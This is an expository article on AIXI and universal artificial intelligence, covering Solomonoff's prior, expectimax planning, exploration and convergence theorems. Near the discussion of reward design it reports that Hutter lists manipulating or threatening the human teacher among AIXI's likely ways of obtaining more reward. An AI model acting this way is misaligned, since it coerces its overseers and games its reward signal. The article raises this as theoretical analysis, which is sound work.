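# AIXI and universal agents: learning and planning over all computable worlds, and the limits of computability

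## The setting: agents, histories and universal prediction

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its world, learns to predict it from experience, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers how to predict when they are unknown. No program can compute AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical reference point rather than a design to build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a thesis that Hutter supervised, disputes that AIXI is the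 gold standard for agents that learn from reward. Both works use the same model of an agent in a world and the same account of how to predict.

### Actions, percepts and histories

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions move motors and send data over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

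The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling bounded rewards to this range doesn't change which behaviour is best. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that a Bayesian agent whose only possible rewards are 0 and 1 can learn as well in the long run as one with finer-grained rewards.

Three definitions carry everything that follows:

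- A **history** is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on.
- A **policy** is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions.
- An **environment** is a rule that maps each history, together with the latest action, to probabilities for the next percept.

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and percepts. Because each percept includes the reward, the environment contains the task as well as the world. For a chess-playing agent, the environment consists of the rules, the opponent and the scoring.

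The setting also separates the agent from its environment, which can affect the agent only through percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but wrong for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

### Discounting and value

An agent that considers only its next reward plays chess badly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates this with a series of games in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of each win. Until the last move, every legal move gives an immediate reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. An agent therefore has to maximise a sum of future rewards, but over an endless future this sum can be infinite. Hutter avoids the problem in that paper by giving the agent a finite lifetime. Most later work uses discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by a weight γₜ, with weights chosen so that their total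 is finite. Γₜ denotes the sum of the weights from step t onwards.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. For a margin ε, it is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left. Under geometric discounting, the weight at step t is γᵗ for a constant γ below 1, and the horizon is the same at every age. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1%, it is 459 steps. If the weights are 1/t² instead, the horizon is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so an agent at step 100 plans about 9,900 steps ahead and an agent at step 10,000 plans nearly a million. The choice of scheme changes what the agent does, but nothing in the theory selects one as correct, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

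The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the weight that remains:

V(π, ν, h) = expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / Γₜ

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a policy that earns nothing now and full reward at every later step has a value of 0.99. A policy is optimal for ν if it achieves the highest possible value after every history.

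### Worlds without repeats or resets

Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process. In such a process the next percept depends only on the latest action and the latest observation, which is called the state. Most Atari video games fit this description if four successive frames count as one observation. The usual algorithms learn by returning to the same states many times. Many analyses also assume ergodicity, which means that whatever the agent does, it can expect to get from any state to any other in finite time. For example, a player who loses an Atari game can start again.

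AIXI's setting makes neither assumption. The next percept may depend on something from a million steps ago, and the latest observation may leave out relevant information. Leike gives the example of a shopper in a supermarket who cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. Hutter treats the whole history as the state, but a history gets longer at each step, so "every state occurs at most once" and the agent cannot average over repeat visits. Even single percepts rarely recur, because the agent Hutter has in mind lives for at most 2³² steps, about four billion, and faces roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept.

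The environment may also contain traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from. A robot that drives off a cliff can't try again, so it has to avoid some mistakes without having made them before.

Past experience is no guide in a world where anything may follow anything, so the missing assumptions must be replaced with the assumption that the true environment belongs to a countable class of candidates. For AIXI, that class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Leike considers this a weak assumption, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable in their current form, and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Genewein and colleagues base it on the conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process with finite resources. Most researchers accept that conjecture, though the physicist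 Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

### Learning by reweighting hypotheses

We first consider prediction without actions. Symbols arrive one at a time, and the task is to give probabilities for the next one.

Suppose there is a countable list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(x) to every finite string x. Give each a positive starting weight w(ν), with weights that add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

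ξ(x) = sum over all ν of w(ν) · ν(x)

and after the string x has appeared, the weight of each hypothesis becomes w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). Hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight at the expense of the others. To predict, one averages the hypotheses' own predictions under the current weights.

A mixture of a fair coin and a two-headed coin starts with weight 1/2 on each. After three heads, the fair coin has weight 1/9 and the two-headed coin 8/9, so the mixture gives the next head a probability of 17/18. A single tail then reduces the two-headed coin's weight to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight also stays at zero. If a hypothesis ν starts with positive weight w(ν), however, the mixture ξ satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every string x. When ν is the true hypothesis, the mixture therefore always gives the data at least a fixed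 fraction of their true probability. The error bounds for Solomonoff's predictor are derived from this inequality.

Equal starting weights seem fair for two coins, but infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Some hypotheses must therefore start with more weight than others.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Solomonoff's answer was to favour hypotheses with short programs. This combines Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, with a principle going back to Epicurus of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend this approach as a formal account of inductive reasoning.

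To measure length, we first fix a universal Turing machine as the reference machine. It can run any program and so acts as the programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−K(x)) over all strings add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights.

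No program computes K. One can approach K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that output x, but one can never be sure that no shorter program exists.

The starting weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. This hardly matters for long strings, but a 100-bit interpreter can shift starting weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Leike points out that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines.

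### Solomonoff's prior

Now feed the reference machine random bits from a fair coin. The machine reads its input in one direction and never takes back what it has printed. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A given program p with |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that the machine must read to the last bit to print x. Otherwise the same program could be counted again with useless bits added to the end.

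A toy version with three programs shows how the prediction works. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 0000…, program B is 5 bits long and prints 0101…, and program C is 6 bits long and prints 011011…. Their raw weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. Dividing each by their sum, 11/64, gives 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. Suppose the string 011 arrives, one symbol at a time.

| String so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
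|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 0 | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 3/11 |
| 01 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first 0 fits all three programs, so their weights stay the same. The 1 that follows had a probability of only 3/11, and it eliminates A, which had the largest weight. B and C now share all the weight, still in a ratio of two to one because C is one bit longer. The final 1 eliminates B and leaves only C, the longest program. The mixture had given 0 the higher probability both times. Its bias towards simplicity only set the starting weights, and two symbols were enough to override it. In the full sum, infinitely many programs fit any string, so M never reaches the certainty shown in the last row.

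### Programs that fall silent

Suppose instead that B prints 01 and then computes forever without printing another symbol. Its weight after 01 is still 2/3, but it adds no probability to either 0 or 1. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is therefore 1/3, and the predicted probability that it is 0 is zero. The missing 2/3 is the probability that no further symbol comes.

A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. For an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, but for a semimeasure they may add up to less. M is a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, and we cannot exclude them in advance, since no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print again. Solomonoff corrected this by rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to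 1, which in the example would give the symbol 1 a probability of 1. Hutter calls the shortfall acceptable and correctable.

### Random worlds

M can learn processes that involve chance, although every term in it comes from a deterministic program. A short instruction of c bits can tell the machine to copy the rest of its input, a sequence of fair coin flips, to its output. This instruction alone contributes 2^(−c) · 2^(−n) to the probability of every n-bit string. This is the hypothesis of a fair coin, with a starting weight of 2^(−c). Other instructions turn the same input into flips of a biased coin or noisy versions of a regular pattern.

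In general, each machine of this kind, fed with coin flips, produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and each such semimeasure comes from some machine. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can compute better and better estimates of the probabilities from below, though we may never know how close they are. One can therefore also write Solomonoff's prior as a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, with starting weights of 2^(−K(ν)). The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and Leike cites a 2011 result by Wood and colleagues for a full equivalence. The literature uses "Solomonoff prior" for both M and the weights. Below, "universal prior" means the weights, and "universal mixture" means the average they produce.

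### Origins

Solomonoff presented the idea at a conference at Caltech in 1960 and published it in two papers in March and June 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) described four models of induction, which he thought were probably equivalent, and said he had few rigorous results. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed program length as a measure of complexity. In 1978 Solomonoff proved the central result, that his predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute those probabilities.

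The theory so far describes a predictor that observes but does not act. In 2000, Hutter extended it to agents by letting the hypothetical programs read the agent's actions as well as print its percepts. He then used the resulting mixture in place of the known probabilities that decision theory requires. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave the full mathematical treatment. Hutter, Quarel and Catt reworked the subject for advanced undergraduates in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is about 500 pages long. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, since it teaches the prerequisites more gently and adds two decades of later results, including approximations that run on a real computer.

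## How AIXI learns a model and plans with it

Programs that read actions as well as print percepts can predict what would follow from each thing the agent might do, and the agent can choose by comparing those predictions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With U for the reference machine, p for a program of |p| bits and m for the last step of the agent's life, the action at step t is

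aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ(p) 2^(−|p|) }

The symbol in parentheses after each "max" or "Σ" shows what it ranges over, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum. The last sum covers every program p with U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, that is, every program that prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ.

### The equation from the inside out

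AIXI learns only through the innermost sum, which excludes every program that gets a past percept wrong. The first t − 1 actions and percepts in the sum are the real history, and the rest, up to step m, are one imagined future. A program counts only if it prints the real percepts and then the imagined ones. It must also print each percept before it reads the next action, because an action can't affect earlier percepts. Each program p that meets these conditions contributes 2^(−|p|), as in Solomonoff's prior.

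The factor in front, rₜ + … + rₘ, is the total reward in that imagined future. Multiplying it by the weight of the programs that predict this future gives that future's contribution to a weighted average. A true average would also require dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the past, but the equation leaves this out because dividing every option by the same number doesn't change which option is best.

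The rest of the formula alternates "max" and "Σ", a calculation known as expectimax. It runs backwards from the end of the agent's life. At the last step, m, it averages over the possible percepts for each action and keeps the best action. It does the same at step m − 1, using the results for step m, and so on back to the present. Chess programs use a similar scheme called minimax, which replaces the average with the opponent's most damaging reply.

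The choice of aₜ₊₁ comes between the sums over eₜ and eₜ₊₁, so the agent in the imagined future chooses knowing the percept it has just received but not the next one. Moving every "max" to the front would commit the agent now to a fixed list of actions, while moving every "max" to the back would make it choose as if it could foresee all its percepts.

If a program prints percepts up to step m − 1 and then prints nothing more, it matches no complete future, so the equation excludes even the rewards it did print. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares this with a step-by-step definition of value, which counts those rewards.

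### The same agent as a planner with a mixture

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, divide the equation into a planning part, which is the expectimax search, and a learning part, which is the weighted sum over programs. They also give an equivalent form in which the learning part is the universal mixture over environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

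AIXI is then the optimal policy for the environment ξ. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi. If Vmax(h) stands for the highest expected total reward from history h to the end of life, then

Vmax(h) = max over a of the sum over e of ξ(e | h, a) · (r + Vmax(h, a, e))

and Vmax is zero after step m.

The first form either keeps a program or eliminates it, while the second reduces an environment's weight gradually. The two agree because, as in Solomonoff's prior, a random process corresponds to a family of programs, one for each string of coin flips. If a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, each pull eliminates programs holding half of the family's remaining weight, just as Bayes' rule halves the weight of a single random hypothesis before rescaling.

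The mixture ξ takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts. AIXI therefore learns about the world only from the percept that follows an action, not from having chosen the action.

The term ξ(e | h, a) is important in the recursion because it depends on the history h, which includes imagined percepts during planning. Veness and colleagues point out that the search has to update the percept probabilities as it goes, to reflect what the agent will know at each point. A plan can therefore include steps such as "try this, and if it fails, go back". When the real percepts arrive, AIXI learns which branch of its plan it is on. Leike notes that reaching a history doesn't change what a Bayes-optimal agent had planned to do there, provided that its discounting is consistent over time.

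### Two levers

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent knows this. Lever B gives a reward of either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent considers the two equally likely.

With one step left, B is worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, so the agent should pull A. With two steps left, the possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan for two steps | Total if B is good | Total if B is bad | Expected total |
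|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A, then B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B, then A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B, then B | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, then B again if it paid, otherwise A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Best choice with advance knowledge of B | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Trying B first gives an expected total reward of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling A twice. The first pull of B has a lower expected reward than a pull of A, 0.5 compared with 0.6, but it shows which kind of lever B is, and this raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.6 to 0.8.

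The first four plans are "open-loop", meaning that they fix both pulls in advance, and the best of them earns 1.2. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) analyses the gap in value between planning that takes future observations into account and planning that doesn't. This gap, 0.1 here, is never negative, because more information can't make an optimal decision-maker do worse. An agent that has to find out about B by pulling it can't achieve the value in the bottom row of the table. Leike proves in general that the best value an agent can expect in a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments.

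An agent needs to account for future belief updates when it plans. An agent that ignores them rates B at 0.5 per pull and A at 0.6, however many pulls remain, so it always chooses A. It learns nothing about B from pulling A, so its beliefs never change. Over a million steps it earns 600,000, whereas an agent that tries B once and then decides can expect almost 800,000. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't face this problem, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts.

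Program lengths now replace the even odds. Let the program for the good B have 5 bits and the program for the bad B have 3. Their raw weights are 1/32 and 1/8, which gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With n steps left, trying B earns n if B is good. If B is bad, it earns nothing on the first pull and 0.6 on each of the other n − 1. The expected total is

0.2n + 0.8 · 0.6 · (n − 1) = 0.68n − 0.48

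against 0.6n for staying with A. With five steps left, A is ahead by 3.0 to 2.92. With exactly six, both options are worth 3.6. From seven steps onwards, trying B wins, at first by 4.28 to 4.2. Putting off the trial doesn't help, since pulling A once and trying B afterwards earns 0.08 less than trying B straight away. With seven steps left, then, AIXI makes an experiment that it expects to fail four times out of five.

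More generally, if the program for the good B is d bits longer than the program for the bad B, trying B is worthwhile when more than 1.5 · 2^d steps remain. Each extra bit doubles this threshold.

The real universal mixture contains many more programs than these two. In some of them, B gives a reward of 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull. AIXI therefore could not rule out later rewards from B after a single zero, and it might try B again if enough time remained.

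### Exploration without a bonus

An agent that learns from reward has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring to learn more. Many practical algorithms handle this trade-off by adding a term to the reward, such as a bonus for novelty. AIXI adds no such term, because its plan already values an experiment by the future reward that the resulting knowledge is expected to bring. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off implicitly and naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

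The difference shows up when the environment is noisy. Suppose a third lever gives no reward but displays a fresh random pattern at every pull. An agent that gets a bonus for surprising observations could pull it forever. Leike describes this failure in agents that seek entropy, meaning observations that are hard to predict. Noise distracts these agents from finding out which environment they are in. AIXI can't use the pattern in any later choice, so it only loses 0.6 in reward each time it pulls the third lever.

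*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) traces the same idea in reinforcement learning to 1959 work by Bellman and Kalaba, who treated the unknown decision process as a random quantity and planned over the agent's future beliefs about it. This is usually intractable even for simple classes of environments. One of the few exceptions is the problem of choosing among independent levers like those above. In 1979, John Gittins found that one can solve it by calculating a single number for each lever separately and always pulling the lever with the highest number.

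For lever B, with probability 0.2 of being good and geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, that number is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 · 0.9), or about 0.71. An agent should therefore prefer B to any lever that reliably pays less than 0.71, although B's expected payment on the next pull is only 0.2. The difference of about 0.51 is the value of being able to keep pulling B if it turns out to be good. No such shortcut exists for AIXI's environments, where one action may change the effects of all the others.

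AIXI explores only when its own beliefs make the experiment look worthwhile. Leike notes that in general classes of environments, it leaves some environments incompletely explored. With certain priors it follows a fixed policy and never tries the better alternative, a result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates.

### What the designer still has to choose

Hutter allows any finite sets of actions and percepts, any "reasonable" universal machine and any large finite lifetime, and says that these choices completely and uniquely define AIXI's actions. Leike disputes the uniqueness because two actions can tie, as they do in the lever example with six steps left, and the definition then permits either. It makes no difference which one the agent takes, though the difficulty of detecting ties is one reason AIXI is uncomputable. The more serious objection is that different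 universal machines give different agents.

The horizon alone can change which action is optimal for an agent. With program lengths of 5 and 3 bits, an agent with five steps to live never tries B, while one with fifty steps tries it immediately. Under geometric discounting over an infinite lifetime, the optimal choice switches from A to B at γ = 5/6, so an agent with γ = 0.8 stays with A and one with γ = 0.9 tries B.

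The designer also can't avoid the choice by making the lifetime infinite and leaving rewards undiscounted. Hutter warns that immortality can cause laziness. For example, a job might require s consecutive days of work without reward to earn s² days of holiday with a reward of 1 each. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The best time to stop working grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an agent that plans for an infinite lifetime works forever and earns no reward.

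Veness and colleagues' version of the equation uses a fixed-length window that moves forward with the agent. This avoids giving the agent a fixed lifetime, but at each step a reward that previously had no weight enters the window. The agent may then change its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The length of each program depends on the reference machine. In the lever example, if the machine made the good B's program 100 bits longer than the bad one's, the agent would not experiment unless more than 1.5 · 2¹⁰⁰ steps remained, roughly 2 · 10³⁰, which is longer than any agent will live. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to train an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would replace an arbitrary starting point with experience, but the agent would no longer start with no specific knowledge.

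The coding of actions and percepts has a similar effect. If the designer scrambles a camera's pixels in some fixed way, the image still contains the same information, but any program that uses it needs extra bits to unscramble it, so simple facts about the scene start with less weight. The length of a time step matters too. The 459-step horizon for γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1% covers 46 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and well over a year for an agent that acts once a day.

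Finally, the designer has to decide what counts as reward. Hutter imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO, with a reward that combines the state of its battery and body with signals from a teacher. The robot would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and Hutter expects that without a teacher it would run out of battery. The equation doesn't distinguish between ways of obtaining reward, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more of it among AIXI's likely behaviours.

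### The cost of a full search

Even a small version of expectimax takes an enormous amount of computation. If an agent has 4 possible actions and 16 possible percepts, each step multiplies the number of futures by 4 · 16 = 64, so a search 10 steps deep has 64¹⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 36 years to choose one action, and an eleventh step would increase that to more than 2,300 years. Veness and colleagues call this running time unacceptable for all but tiny horizons.

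Expectimax still takes far less computation than comparing whole policies. Over the same 10 steps, a policy must specify an action for each of about 73 billion possible sequences of percepts, and the number of different policies has about 44 billion digits. Working backwards avoids listing the policies, because the best action after one sequence of percepts doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another.

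The time this search takes doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. If the mixture contained only a hundred environments with known probabilities, the tree would have just as many leaves, but a computer could in principle finish the search and return the exact answer. Monte Carlo methods can cut the time considerably by sampling only some of the futures.

The prior makes exact weights impossible to compute even when the search tree is tiny. With two actions, two percepts and one step left, the tree has four leaves. Weighting each leaf exactly still requires determining which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the right percepts. Some of those programs run forever without printing anything, so even an arbitrarily fast computer could not finish the calculation.

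## What the theorems guarantee

Nobody can run AIXI, so the case for treating it as an ideal rests on theorems. The strongest theorems cover prediction without actions, where the total error of Solomonoff's predictor stays finite even over an endless sequence. The guarantees for agents are weaker because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

### The total error of a universal predictor

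Let μ be the process that generates the sequence, with starting weight w(μ) in the mixture ξ. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) from the first section, known as dominance, holds because w(μ) · μ(x) is one term in a sum that has no negative terms. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives a limit on the predictor's error from it in three steps:

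1. Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)), however long x is.
2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per symbol. The expected value of each term is a relative entropy, which measures how far the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are from the true ones and is never negative. Over all time, these expected values add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)).
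3. The squared error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over all possible symbols. It never exceeds the relative entropy, so its expected total is also at most ln(1/w(μ)).

Under the universal prior, w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), and the limit becomes K(μ) · ln 2. For a process whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 693, even if the sequence never ends.

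For example, if a mixture gives equal weight to a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and the true coin is two-headed, the mixture gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first flip, then 5/6, 9/10, 17/18 and so on. The squared errors add up to about 0.21, below the upper bound of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The theorem limits how many bad predictions there can be but not when they happen. In a binary sequence, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 comes with an equal error in the probability of a 0, so their squares add 0.02 to the total. For a 1,000-bit process, the expected number of steps with errors at least that large is therefore at most about 34,700, and some of them may come very late. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, because some very late steps,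 such as step 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions. A short program can follow the true pattern until such a step and then depart from it, and no data before that step is evidence against the program.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose the predictor has to name the next symbol and always names the one it considers most likely. If the sequence is deterministic, the predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes. When it names the wrong symbol, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves ξ(x) for the sequence so far. But ξ(x) can't fall below w(μ), because μ gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. If w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), the predictor can make at most K(μ) mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program. In the earlier example with three programs, program C's starting weight of 1/11 allowed at most three mistakes, and the mixture made two.

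If the process involves chance, even a predictor that uses μ itself makes mistakes. Let E be its expected number of mistakes and S the total expected squared error of the mixture. Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of mistakes exceeds E by at most 2S + 2√(E · S), so it is E + O(√E). For a 1,000-bit process on which the predictor using μ makes a million mistakes, the mixture makes at most about 54,000 more, or 5.4%. At 100 million mistakes, the excess is at most about 0.5%. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* contains an earlier version of this result.

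The square root comes from steps where two symbols are almost equally likely. Suppose the two predictors name different symbols, whose true probabilities differ by x. The mixture's choice then adds x mistakes on average, but to prefer the less likely symbol, the mixture must have made a squared error of at least x²/2. Since the total squared error is limited, the mixture can make the most extra mistakes if its errors are spread over many steps where x is small. If the predictors disagree on Q steps, the excess is at most √(2 · Q · S). Leike shows that for binary sequences the square-root term disappears if the true probabilities always stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

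No other predictor can have a much better guarantee. Hutter shows that for every predictor, some class of processes includes one on which it makes about as many mistakes as the general limit allows. Similar limits hold for any bounded loss, such as the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella in the sun or getting wet without one, provided that the decision doesn't affect the sequence, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. AIXI's actions do change what it observes, so these results don't limit how much reward it misses.

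### Averages over environments

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, since it is the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal mixture. This alone guarantees nothing about its reward in the true environment, because an agent with absurd prior weights can also be Bayes-optimal under those weights.

Bayes-optimality has consequences for performance across environments, however, because the value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. Shane Legg and Hutter used such an average in 2007 to define intelligence. They had collected definitions from many fields and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the notation used here, the formula is

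Υ(π) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the start. Success in any environment counts, but success in simple environments counts most. The sum is the value of π in the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

In the previous section's two-lever example, the agent had seven steps, lever A always paid 0.6, and lever B was good with probability 0.2 and bad with probability 0.8. If these two versions of B were the only environments, always pulling A would score 0.6, while trying B once and then staying with the better lever would score 4.28/7, or about 0.611. The second policy does worse when B is bad, which has the greater weight, but it gains enough when B is good to have a higher score overall.

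No policy can score 0 or 1, since the class includes one environment that always gives full reward and another that never gives any. Leike proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such a policy can follow a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps and then do anything, because discounting makes later rewards count for little. The table exists, although no general procedure could compile it. A policy can therefore score close to AIXI without being able to learn after step k. The scores also depend on the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter later argued from this that the measure is subjective.

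Pareto optimality compares policies without averaging over environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in one, its weighted average would be higher, because every weight is positive. No such policy can exist, because the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest weighted average.

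Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the condition does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent. He also proved that AIXI satisfies a stronger version, which limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by giving up value in another. Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI only in an environment with a 10-bit program, where it loses 0.01. It can then gain at most 2⁵ times as much, or 0.32, in an environment with a 15-bit program, and at most 0.0003 in one with a 5-bit program. This stronger property is equivalent to having the highest weighted average value, so it depends on the weights in the same way as the intelligence score.

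### Learning the value of one's own policy

The theorem of on-policy value convergence concerns the true environment. Suppose an agent follows a policy π in an environment μ that has positive weight in the mixture. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows. In other words, the agent's estimate of how much reward its policy will bring becomes correct. Hutter proved a weaker form of this in 2005, and Leike gives the version stated here.

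The proof again uses dominance. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's interaction with its environment is an ordinary sequence, and the mixture gives each history at least w(μ) times its true probability. The mixture's probabilities for all future events, given the history so far, therefore approach the true ones. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values under the mixture and under μ can't differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

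The theorem doesn't imply that the policy is good. With levers A and B and geometric discounting at γ = 0.8, the agent pulls A forever and correctly expects a reward of 0.6 per pull. If B would give a reward of 1 each time, the agent never finds out, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

Solomonoff's predictor can test all its hypotheses against each symbol it receives, but an agent can use a percept to test only what its hypotheses predict for the action it took. To know that its policy is the best, the agent would also have to know what other actions would have led to, and the theorem covers those actions only if the policy keeps taking them.

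### The self-optimising theorem

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

The proof compares policies by their shortfall, the difference between the best possible value in an environment and the value the policy achieves there. The policy used for comparison is self-optimising.

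w(μ) · (Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ)
≤ weighted average of the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfalls in all environments
≤ weighted average of the rival's shortfalls in all environments

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average of values. As the lifetime grows, the rival's average shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, so the last line goes to zero too. Dividing by w(μ) gives the result.

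The agent doesn't need to know the rival policy or imitate it. But dividing by w(μ) can make the guarantee extremely weak. For a 1,000-bit environment, the rival's shortfall is multiplied by 1/w(μ), which is about 10³⁰¹. The limit on prediction error for the same environment is only 693, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/w(μ).

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. For a lifetime of m steps, Hutter's rival acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. The share of the lifetime spent exploring and the errors in the estimate are both of order m^(−1/3), so the losses from both vanish as m grows. Suppose the rival's average shortfall is exactly m^(−1/3) in every environment. The theorem then guarantees that, in an environment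 with a starting weight of 2^(−10), the Bayes-optimal agent's average reward is within 0.1 of the best possible once the lifetime reaches about 10¹² steps. For a weight of 2^(−1000), the same guarantee requires about 10⁹⁰⁶ steps. The agent may do far better than the theorem guarantees.

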